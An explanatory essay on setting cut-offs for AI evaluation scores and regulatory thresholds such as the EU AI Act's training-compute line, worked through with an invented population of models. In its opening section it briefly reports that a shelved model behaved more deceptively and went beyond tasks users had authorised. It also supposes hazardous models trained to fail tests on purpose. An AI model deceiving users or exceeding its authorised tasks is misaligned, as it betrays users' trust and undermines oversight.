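# Setting cut-offs on a single AI evaluation score when the groups overlap

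## What a cut-off does when two groups share a range of scores

A cut-off is the value on a scale at which a decision changes. Examples are the pass mark in an exam, the reading above which doctors diagnose high blood pressure, and the hormone level some sports federations use to decide who can compete in the women's category. A cut-off is easy to apply and explain, but it puts some cases on the wrong side whenever the groups it is meant to separate overlap, which they usually do. For example, some healthy people have higher readings than some sick people. Moving the cut-off changes how many mistakes of each kind there are and who suffers them, but it doesn't eliminate mistakes.

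AI developers and regulators now use cut-offs, or something close to them, for three sorts of decision.

One is access, meaning who may use all or part of a service. For example, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. An account that seems to belong to a minor stays active but moves to a version with extra safeguards and some limits on features.

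Another is deployment, meaning whether a company releases a model at all. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which implies a cut-off, though not necessarily a numerical one.

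The last is membership of a legal class. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once the computing used to train it passes a set amount, and it gives the developers of such models extra duties.

Each of these decisions uses a marker to detect a target condition. The *marker* is the one measured quantity on which the rule decides, such as an estimated age, a test score, or an amount of training compute. The *target condition* is what the rule is meant to detect, such as being a minor, being unsafe to release, or posing a risk to society at large. The rule relies on the marker because it can be measured now, whereas the target condition is hidden or becomes apparent only when it is too late to act on it.

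Regulators use training compute because large training runs tend to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. There can be exceptions at both steps. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about such thresholds to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. When a proxy is imperfect, some models above the cut-off lack the target condition and some below it have it. The *overlap* is the range of marker values in which models with the condition and models without it both occur.

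A cut-off also differs from a *capability threshold*, which is a described ability, with no number attached, at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. "Critical" refers to an ability, so someone still has to decide which test results would count as evidence for or against it, using a cut-off or a judgment that serves the same purpose. Schuett and colleagues include adequate safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold, but acknowledge in a note that not everyone does.

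### An invented population

The damage from overlap depends on a few quantities, which are easier to see in an invented example with round numbers.

Suppose 1,000 AI models take the same test, and each model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Fifty of the models are hazardous, meaning they could give real help to someone planning a serious attack, and the other 950 are harmless. The *base rate*, which is the share of all tested cases that have the target condition, is therefore 5%. Harmless models score 50 on average and hazardous models 70. Within each group, scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of each group score within 10 points of the group's average.

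The *separation* between the groups, which statisticians write d′ and pronounce "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of that common standard deviation:

d′ = (70 − 50) / 10 = 2

A separation of 2 is respectable, and the difference between the two averages shows that the test works, but the groups' scores still overlap. The lowest score among 50 hazardous models would typically fall in the high 40s, and the highest among 950 harmless ones in the low 80s. Catching every hazardous model would therefore require a cut-off below the harmless average, which would also flag well over half of the harmless models. To avoid flagging any harmless model, the cut-off would have to be above 80, and all but a handful of the hazardous models would pass.

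A cut-off of 60, halfway between the averages, flags every model that scores above it. Sixty is one standard deviation below the hazardous average, and in a normal distribution 84% of cases lie above that point, so the rule flags about 42 of the 50 hazardous models and misses about 8. This 84% is the rule's *sensitivity*, the proportion of cases with the target condition that it flags. Sixty is also one standard deviation above the harmless average, so the rule leaves 84% of harmless models unflagged. This is its *specificity*, the proportion of cases without the target condition that it leaves unflagged.

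With an error rate of 16% on each side, the rule flags about 151 of the 950 harmless models and 42 hazardous ones, roughly 193 in total. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that have the target condition, is therefore only about 22%, and nearly four in five flags go to developers of harmless models.

That figure follows from the base rate, not from a fault in the test. If half of the 1,000 models were hazardous, the same test with the same cut-off would have a positive predictive value of 84%. If only 1% were, it would be about 5%. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the rule performs within each group, so they don't change when the mix of groups changes (as long as the groups themselves stay the same), but the positive predictive value does. A common mistake is to hear that a test is "84% accurate" and conclude that a flagged model is 84% likely to be hazardous.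 For the original 1,000 models, a developer who did this would overestimate the probability nearly fourfold.

Flagged models that score near the cut-off have an even lower chance of being hazardous than 22%, which is the average for all flagged models. A score of exactly 60 is equally typical of both groups, so a model with that score still has the same 5% chance of being hazardous as it had before testing. The chance reaches one half only at a score of about 75.

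Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, misleads in a different way. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a useless program that always answered "no melanoma" could reach a similar figure. The same problem arises in the invented population, where 95% of the models are harmless. A rule that flags no models is right 95% of the time, while the rule with the line at 60 is right 84% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore ranks flagging nothing above testing, which is a good reason to keep the two error rates separate.

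Terms differ between fields, which causes some confusion. Machine-learning researchers, including Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The meaning of "false positive" also depends on which group counts as "positive". NIST, the US standards institute, tests software that estimates age from photographs, and it counts a false positive when the software places someone under the required age above it. If being under age is the target condition, the same error is a false negative. Either convention is fine, but figures from different sources shouldn't be compared without checking which one each source uses.

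The same terms apply to AI systems in use. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age detection classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. If being a minor is the target condition, the system's sensitivity is about 88%. The site puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% miss rate would come to some 12 million people. OpenAI could lower that number without improving the system if it treated more doubtful accounts as belonging to minors, but it would then place more adults in the restricted version.

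### What moving the line buys

In the invented population, lowering the cut-off to 53.6 raises sensitivity to 95% but reduces specificity to 64%. Raising it by the same amount instead, to 66.4, reduces sensitivity to 64% and raises specificity to 95%.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hazardous models flagged (of 50) | Harmless models flagged (of 950) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
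| 53.6 | 95% | 64% | about 47 | about 341 | 12% |
| 60 | 84% | 84% | about 42 | about 151 | 22% |
| 66.4 | 64% | 95% | about 32 | about 48 | 40% |

Although the percentages are symmetrical, the numbers of models are not. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 53.6 catches five more hazardous models and flags about 190 more harmless ones, or roughly 35 harmless models for each extra hazardous one. Raising it from 60 to 66.4 spares about 103 harmless models and misses ten more hazardous ones, a ratio of about ten to one. Whether it is worthwhile to flag 35 harmless models to catch one more hazardous one depends on the consequences of a flag and of a miss, which the test scores don't measure. It is clearly worthwhile if a flag means a week of extra testing and a miss means a catastrophe, but clearly not if a flag means that a small developer can never release its product and a miss means some additional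 spam.

A *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve, shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off. (The name comes from wartime radar, where operators had to decide which blips were aircraft.) Each cut-off gives one point. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmless cases that the rule wrongly flags, which is one minus the specificity, and the vertical axis shows the sensitivity. The three cut-offs in the table give points at 5% across and 64% up, 16% across and 84% up, and 36% across and 95% up. Joined together, the points for all cut-offs form a line from the bottom left corner, where the rule flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. This line is a straight diagonal if the marker is worthless, since any rule based on it flags the same share of both groups, and it runs through the top left corner if the marker is perfect.

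Choosing a cut-off means choosing a point on the curve. Getting a better curve takes a marker that separates the groups more. With a d′ of 1 instead of 2, a cut-off at the midpoint would have a sensitivity and specificity of only 69%; with a d′ of 4, both would be about 98%. Many arguments about where to put the cut-off come from dissatisfaction with the marker, and moving the cut-off won't resolve them.

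The area under the curve condenses the whole arc into one number between 0.5, for a worthless marker, and 1, for a perfect one. It has a plain meaning. Pick one hazardous and one harmless model at random: the area is the probability that the hazardous one has the higher score. For two normal distributions with equal spread it depends on d′ alone,

area = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. With a d′ of 2 the area is Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

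The test's area of 0.92 looks excellent, yet almost four in five of its flags are wrong. Both figures are correct because the area compares one hazardous model with one harmless model, while the population has 19 harmless models for every hazardous one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that the area can be misleading when one class is very rare. The area also doesn't depend on any particular cut-off, so knowing it is not enough for a regulator to choose one.

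Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing which cases truly have the target condition. In the invented population, this is stipulated. In melanoma research, expert labels provide it, and a program's answers can be compared with them. For hazardous AI models, there may be no such label unless an attack occurs, and without one a rule's sensitivity is a guess.

### Overlap in the groups and noise in the score

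A model can land on the wrong side of a line for two quite different reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

The first reason is true overlap, meaning that some harmless models really are better at the test than some hazardous ones. A harmless model might know a lot of textbook biology and answer the questions well, but be no help with the practical steps where an attacker would get stuck. A hazardous model might score modestly overall but be very good at the one thing that matters. The harmless model would still score higher even if both were tested a thousand times. Measuring the same marker more precisely would not correct this order, but using a different marker or adding others might.

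The second reason is noise. A score is one draw from many that the same model could have produced, with other questions from the same pool or another run of the same questions. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that repeated measurement would average to. For a test of n independent questions, each right or wrong, on which a model gets a proportion p right, the part that comes from the choice of questions is approximately

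standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

With 200 questions and 60% correct, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors either way, which should contain the long-run score about 95% of the time, runs from 53 to 67. That is slightly wider than the distance between the lowest and highest cut-offs in the table above. If the cut-off were 60, a model with a long-run score of 58 would still reach it in roughly three runs out of ten, so whether its developer faces extra duties would depend on chance.

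Testers can reduce this kind of noise by using more questions. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it, and 800 questions would bring it down to about 1.7 points. Testers can also estimate the noise from the data they already have. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping, the most common method in machine learning, in which testers draw many alternative test sets at random from the existing one, score the model on each, and measure how much the scores vary.

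In the invented population, a less noisy test would improve the decisions only slightly, because almost all of the errors come from true overlap between the groups. The standard deviation of 10 points within each group includes both real differences between models and noise. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the total variance of 100 is the sum of these two parts. If the test has 200 questions, noise accounts for about 12 of the 100. An endless test would remove that noise, reducing the standard deviation from 10 to about 9.4 and raising the separation from 2 to 2.1. A cut-off at 60 would then miss 7 hazardous models instead of 8 and flag about 136 harmless ones instead of 151.

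Suppose instead that the test had only 38 questions and produced the same two bell curves. Noise would then account for about 64 of the variance of 100. An endless test would cut the standard deviation to 6 and raise the separation to 3.3, and the line at 60 would miss 2 hazardous models and flag about 45 harmless ones. Lengthening the test would then help far more than debating where to put the line. The histogram of single scores is the same in both situations, so only repeated measurement or a calculation like the one above can tell them apart.

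Some errors in a score also remain however often the test is repeated. The standard error of 3.5 points leaves them out, because it covers only the variation from which questions happened to be chosen. A model's result depends partly on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, time and computing that testers give it. A model with poor tools will score too low every time, and the small scatter in its scores can make them look reliable. Repetition also can't correct for a test set that leaves out part of what the system will meet in use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that if a sample under-represents some groups of people, both the score and the stated confidence in it may fail to hold for them.

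### Four ways to draw the line

The groups may still overlap even when the marker is as good as anyone can make it. People who have faced this problem defend four positions.

Some people want one fixed cut-off, published in advance and the same for everybody, so that everyone knows the rule before anything is measured. Others would set the cut-off by the harm each kind of error does, lowering it when a miss is worse than a false alarm and raising it when a false alarm is worse. Others would set two cut-offs and gather more evidence, instead of giving a verdict, when a score falls in the *undecided band* between them. And some think the decision should not rest on a single indicator, and would use several, either side by side or weighted and added into one *composite score*.

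## The case for one fixed, published line

A single fixed line is the easiest of the four positions to follow. Its defenders argue that a published number gives everyone the same notice and is easy to check, and that a developer whose model scores above it can't persuade an official to ignore the result. World Athletics' one-off gene test for the women's category, introduced in 2025, has some of the same appeal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, makes a related case for the thresholds in AI companies' own safety rules. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it says that setting thresholds before development gives companies and regulators time to deal with a hazard before it appears, and that without them decisions may become "more ad hoc".

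### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this as the choice between a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives, whereas a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable in the circumstances. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work each involves in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A good rule takes more work at the start, since someone has to find the right number, but drivers, police and courts can then apply it easily. A standard is quick to write but takes more work each time someone has to interpret it. Rules are therefore the better choice when the same question comes up often, and standards when cases are rare and unlike each other.

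A rule also limits discretion. An official who decides case by case can favour a national champion, give way to the company with the best lawyers, or be inconsistent. But a rule also catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct. For example, someone driving at 55 on an empty, dry road may break the speed limit when someone driving at 45 on ice doesn't. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion, which correspond to false positives and misses.

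Kaplow's argument doesn't obviously favour a rule for the most advanced AI. Only a few companies train the largest models, the models differ, and each decision matters a lot, so a regulator could examine a dozen companies one by one. The argument is stronger for other developers, who need to know that they are outside the class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate, lower line of 10^23 training operations, which indicates whether a model counts as "general-purpose", on the grounds that many developers have to assess themselves and the conditions should be simple to check. A small firm can count its operations in an afternoon, but it would struggle to prove that its model has no dangerous abilities.

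### Why regulators count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate it. For many large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it for 30 days, would perform about 10^25 operations.

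Every quantity in these formulas is part of the plan for a training run. A developer has to choose the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips before training starts, so it can work out the total before the model exists. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model, and a count of users needs a product. Knowing the total early is a large advantage if the aim is to have security in place before there is anything to steal.

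Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of the marker. They stress that compute is hard to game, as well as being linked to capability. A developer could adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else, but cutting training compute while using the same methods generally produces a worse model. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. More compute also costs more money, which keeps small developers out of scope and makes it unlikely that anyone would cross the line by accident. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a final training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, while the European Commission has put the cost at tens of millions of euros.

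Even so, the count is approximate, because the guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. This matters little for the largest developers. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows 30% in about ten weeks.

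The choice of which computing to count matters more. The Act covers all computing that enhances the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that developers fine-tune a model many times and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. That figure is from 2024 and is probably too low for some newer models, whose developers have used a lot of computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main run.

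### How the EU procedure works

The EU combines a broad standard with a numerical rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because this standard can't be applied by calculation alone, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can rebut this presumption but bears the burden of proof.

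Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the line, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should make their estimate before the main training run begins, so a notification may be due months before there is a model to test. A developer that expects to stay below the line has to keep counting in case the total grows.

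The developer may send arguments with the notification to show that its model, "exceptionally", doesn't present systemic risks. It can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and the guidelines strongly advise adding details such as the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission looks at whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and the further the model is above the line, the harder this will be to show. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still belongs in the class. The safeguards do count towards meeting the duties that come with it.

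Those duties begin when the model reaches the line and continue while the developer contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 gives the developer a two-week deadline but doesn't set one for the Commission.

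A model below the line can still enter the class if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent members and has held its first meeting. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex's own cut-off, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. After six months, the developer of a designated model can request a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons.

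Developers with a model in the class have expensive duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

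American lawmakers have used a line ten times higher. Heim and Koessler describe the earliest version, a 2023 presidential order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws use the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, uses it to define a "frontier model", and New York's RAISE Act, which also uses it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from the European line to the American one in about 20 months.

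California's version is closer to a purely fixed line because the compute threshold is part of the definition. A developer can't get a model above the threshold exempted by arguing that it is harmless, and the state can't add a model below the threshold even if it is dangerous. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company that trains one large model avoids them, whatever that model can do.

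### How many models are above the line

The EU's line was meant for very few companies. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which offers a voluntary way to meet the Act's duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply. They said the line applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

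These numbers count different things, models and companies, and a hundred models might come from 15 companies. But the number of companies is likely to grow too. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so more developers will be able to afford a training run of 10^25 operations even if the law doesn't change.

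The deeper problem is that the line stays fixed while the group it is meant to capture changes. The Commission confirms in the guidelines that it doesn't take "the most advanced models" to mean a fixed level of capability. Suppose a line starts level with the largest training run in the world. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, it will be 64 times the size of the line after three years. Models that were once among the most advanced stay over the line after newer ones have overtaken them, and new, mediocre models join them.

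When the measured quantity keeps growing, a fixed line's positive predictive value falls as more models cross it. Suppose that 15 models at any time really are among the most advanced and that all of them are above the line. If 20 models are above it, three quarters of the flags are correct. If 300 are above it, only 5% of the flags are correct, although the rule still has perfect sensitivity. The European Commission seems to recognise this problem, since its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". A later section covers how regulators revise such lines.

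### Expensive models that can do little, and cheap ones that can do a lot

A model above the line may be unremarkable because it is old, or because its developer used poor data or wasteful methods, or trained it for a narrow purpose. Under the guidelines, for example, a system that only transcribes speech or only enlarges images is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took ten times the lower line of 10^23 operations. The Frontier Model Forum warns that compute thresholds may "inundate evaluators" with large models whose capabilities are benign.

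Misses are more worrying, and they can arise in several ways, including distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Under the guidelines, the developer needn't count the compute used to train the large "parent" model. Suppose the parent is the earlier 200-billion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. Training a 20-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens of the parent's output would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating that text would take roughly another 4 × 10^24, which the developer has to count if the text isn't public. The total of 5.2 × 10^24 is about half of the limit. Including the parent's training would raise it to 1.7 × 10^25, well over the limit. The student will usually be weaker than its parent, but it may be much stronger than its own training compute suggests.

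Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress and not evasion, which is true but doesn't help a regulator who wants to find dangerous models. They also cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, a range that includes the European line.

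The 10^25 line doesn't count computing at run time. A user can get better results from the same trained model by letting it work on a problem for longer or try it many times. Under the EU's code, developers should still consider the computing available at run time when they assess risk.

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits. Compute is correlated with how well a model predicts its data, which is correlated with its abilities, which are correlated with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. These numbers are invented, but they show how each correlation can be strong while compute is still a poor predictor of risk.

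### The line as a first filter

Defenders of the compute line reasonably reply that it is only needed to identify which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" and say that it should not determine which safeguards a developer ultimately needs. Other laws use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

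In the invented population of 1,000 models, the test with a cut-off of 53.6 flagged about 47 of the 50 hazardous models and 341 harmless ones, so only 12% of flags were correct. Suppose evaluators use this test as a filter and give the flagged models a better one, with 95% sensitivity and specificity and errors unrelated to those of the first. About 45 hazardous models and 17 harmless ones would fail it, so nearly three quarters of the final verdicts against a model would be correct. But the three hazardous models that scored below 53.6 would never take the second test.

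So the defence holds only under four conditions. Someone has to examine the flagged models more closely, using a better marker than compute. Until that is done, being flagged should have only modest, reversible consequences; Heim and Koessler themselves say that cruder proxies should go with less costly and less definitive requirements. Harmless models that are flagged need to be cleared quickly. And because models below the line don't get the closer examination, there has to be some other way to find the dangerous ones among them.

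The Act partly meets the first of these conditions. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers above the line must evaluate their own models, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluation, though requesting documents is still some way short of testing a model. There is also no agreed better marker for the second stage. The guidelines left the tools for measuring "high-impact capabilities" to later legislation, and 10^25 was still the only number in Article 51 in July 2026. The European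 Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, has published expert proposals, including one for a composite of benchmarks.

The Act does less well on modest consequences and a quick exit. The developer of a harmless model gets the full set of duties at once and keeps them until the Commission accepts its arguments, however long that takes. Heim and Koessler consider the Act largely consistent with their idea of a filter, and most of the duties are forms of scrutiny. But evaluation, incident reporting and strong security cost much more than a notification. The code's chairs asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption and for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Both requests become more urgent if hundreds of models cross the line, because the filter is of little use unless staff have time to examine the models it catches.

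Designation is meant to catch dangerous models that fall below the line, and in principle it can. But the Commission first has to learn that such a model is dangerous, and the Act doesn't require its developer to test it for systemic risk. The scientific panel can raise an alert, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Office can also ask for the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, but the Act exempts many free and open-source models from this duty unless they are already in the systemic-risk class. A capable open model made cheaply by distillation could therefore fall below the line and have no documentation for the AI Office to request.

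The Act also uses one number for two purposes that call for different thresholds. A filter should be low, because a wrongly flagged model gets a second look while a missed one doesn't. On that view, 10^25 may be too high, and flagging hundreds of models would be acceptable if a flag imposed little burden. A threshold that triggers the full duties for "the most advanced models" should be high, and on that view 10^25 is already too low or soon will be.

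## The case for setting the line by the cost of each error

Whether a cut-off of 10^25 operations is too high or too low depends on how much a flag burdens a developer and how much harm a missed model could do to everyone else. Supporters of cost-based cut-offs think the same is true of every cut-off, and that none is correct until someone states how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A regulator who publishes a number without stating this has still made the comparison.

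The idea has a long history in medicine. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed using statistical decision theory to choose cut-offs for tests with a continuous scale. They noted that the best cut-off depends on whether the doctor is concerned with harm to health, financial costs or the information the test provides.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a model with a given score is hazardous. If the regulator flags the model, there is a probability of 1 − p that this is a false alarm, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If the regulator lets it pass, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

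p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is hazardous. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before the test multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the score is among hazardous models than among harmless ones. The odds before the test are the share of models with the target condition divided by the share without it. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule:

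flag when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (share without the condition / share with it)

In the invented population of 1,000 models, 5% are hazardous, so the last fraction is 95/5, or 19. The two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width centred on 50 and 70, which gives

likelihood ratio = e^(0.2 × (score − 60))

The likelihood ratio is 1 at a score of 60 and grows about 2.7-fold with every five points. If both errors are equally bad, the regulator should flag a model only when the ratio exceeds 19, which means a score above 74.7. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio need only exceed 0.95, and the line falls to 59.7.

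| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off | Lowest probability of hazard that justifies a flag | Hazardous models missed (of 50) | Harmless models flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 50% | about 34 | about 6 |
| 20 | 59.7 | 4.8% | about 8 | about 157 |
| 100 | 51.7 | 1% | about 2 | about 411 |

If a false alarm counts as much as a miss, the rule sets the line at 74.7, which misses two thirds of the hazardous models. The line is that high because there are 19 harmless models for every hazardous one. It produces about 40 errors in total, compared with 159 for a line at 60 and 50 for flagging nothing.

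If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a line at 60 would be almost useless. It would miss about 8 models, which costs as much as 793 false alarms, and its 151 false alarms would bring the total to 944. Flagging all 1,000 models without testing them would cost 950. A line at 51.7 would reduce the total to 579.

Doubling the cost ratio lowers the line by about 3.5 points, and so does doubling the odds that a model is hazardous. With a cost ratio of 20, the line would be at 68 if 1% of models were hazardous and at 45 if half of them were. A regulator who switches from testing every model to testing only those that already look suspicious should therefore lower the line, even if the cost of each error stays the same.

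The rule gives a single cut-off only if a higher score always means a model is more likely to be hazardous. If some developers trained hazardous models to fail the test on purpose, a very low score could also be suspicious, and the rule might flag models at both ends of the scale.

### What Youden's index assumes

Many medical researchers choose a cut-off without mentioning costs at all. They pick the one with the highest value of Youden's index, which dates from 1950:

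J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the invented population it peaks at a cut-off of 60, where it is 0.84 + 0.84 − 1, or 0.68. It would peak there whether 5% or 50% of the models were hazardous, because neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on the base rate. This makes the index look neutral, and researchers can use it without estimating anything difficult.

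Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the index only appears neutral. It gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. But in the invented population, a point of sensitivity is half a hazardous model and a point of specificity is 9.5 harmless ones, so trading them one for one treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio would be 99 at a base rate of 1%, and the two errors would count equally only at a base rate of 50%.

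Smits illustrates the problem with two made-up groups of 120 people. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, but 25% of one group and 75% of the other are ill. If both errors are equally bad, the best of three possible cut-offs is the highest one in the healthier group and the middle one in the sicker group. Youden's index picks the middle one in both. Using it amounts to counting a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm in the healthier group, but only a third as bad in the sicker one. Few doctors would endorse that difference, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who judges a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

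Smits objects to using the index by default, but he accepts it in some cases. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, it makes sense to give misses a lot of weight, as the index does. He also points out that researchers still developing a test don't need a cut-off yet, and can use the area under the ROC curve to judge whether the test is any good.

### Treatment thresholds and decision curves

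It is often easier to say how likely a disease would have to be before treatment is worthwhile than to put a price on missing it. The two statements contain the same information. If B is how much a sick patient gains from treatment and H is how much a healthy patient loses from it, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If the gain is four times the loss, the threshold is 20%.

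A test complicates this because it can be wrong and may itself be harmful. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) accounts for both problems with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could change what the doctor does.

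But patients and doctors differ on how they weigh the errors, so a single threshold may not suit everyone. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method that compares tests across a whole range of thresholds. For each threshold probability t, the analyst counts the true and false positives among n cases and calculates

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

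The analyst then does the same for treating everyone and for treating no one, and plots all the results against t. At any threshold, the strategy with the highest net benefit is best.

In the invented population, the fixed line at 60 has a net benefit of 0.042 − 0.151 × 5/95, or about 0.034, at a threshold of 5%. This is as good as catching 34 hazardous models per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging every model and flagging none both have a net benefit of zero at this threshold. The line at 60 beats both alternatives for any threshold between about 1% and 22%, which correspond to a miss being about 101 and 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and one who thinks it is 80 times as bad could therefore agree that using this line is better than not testing, although each would prefer a different line.

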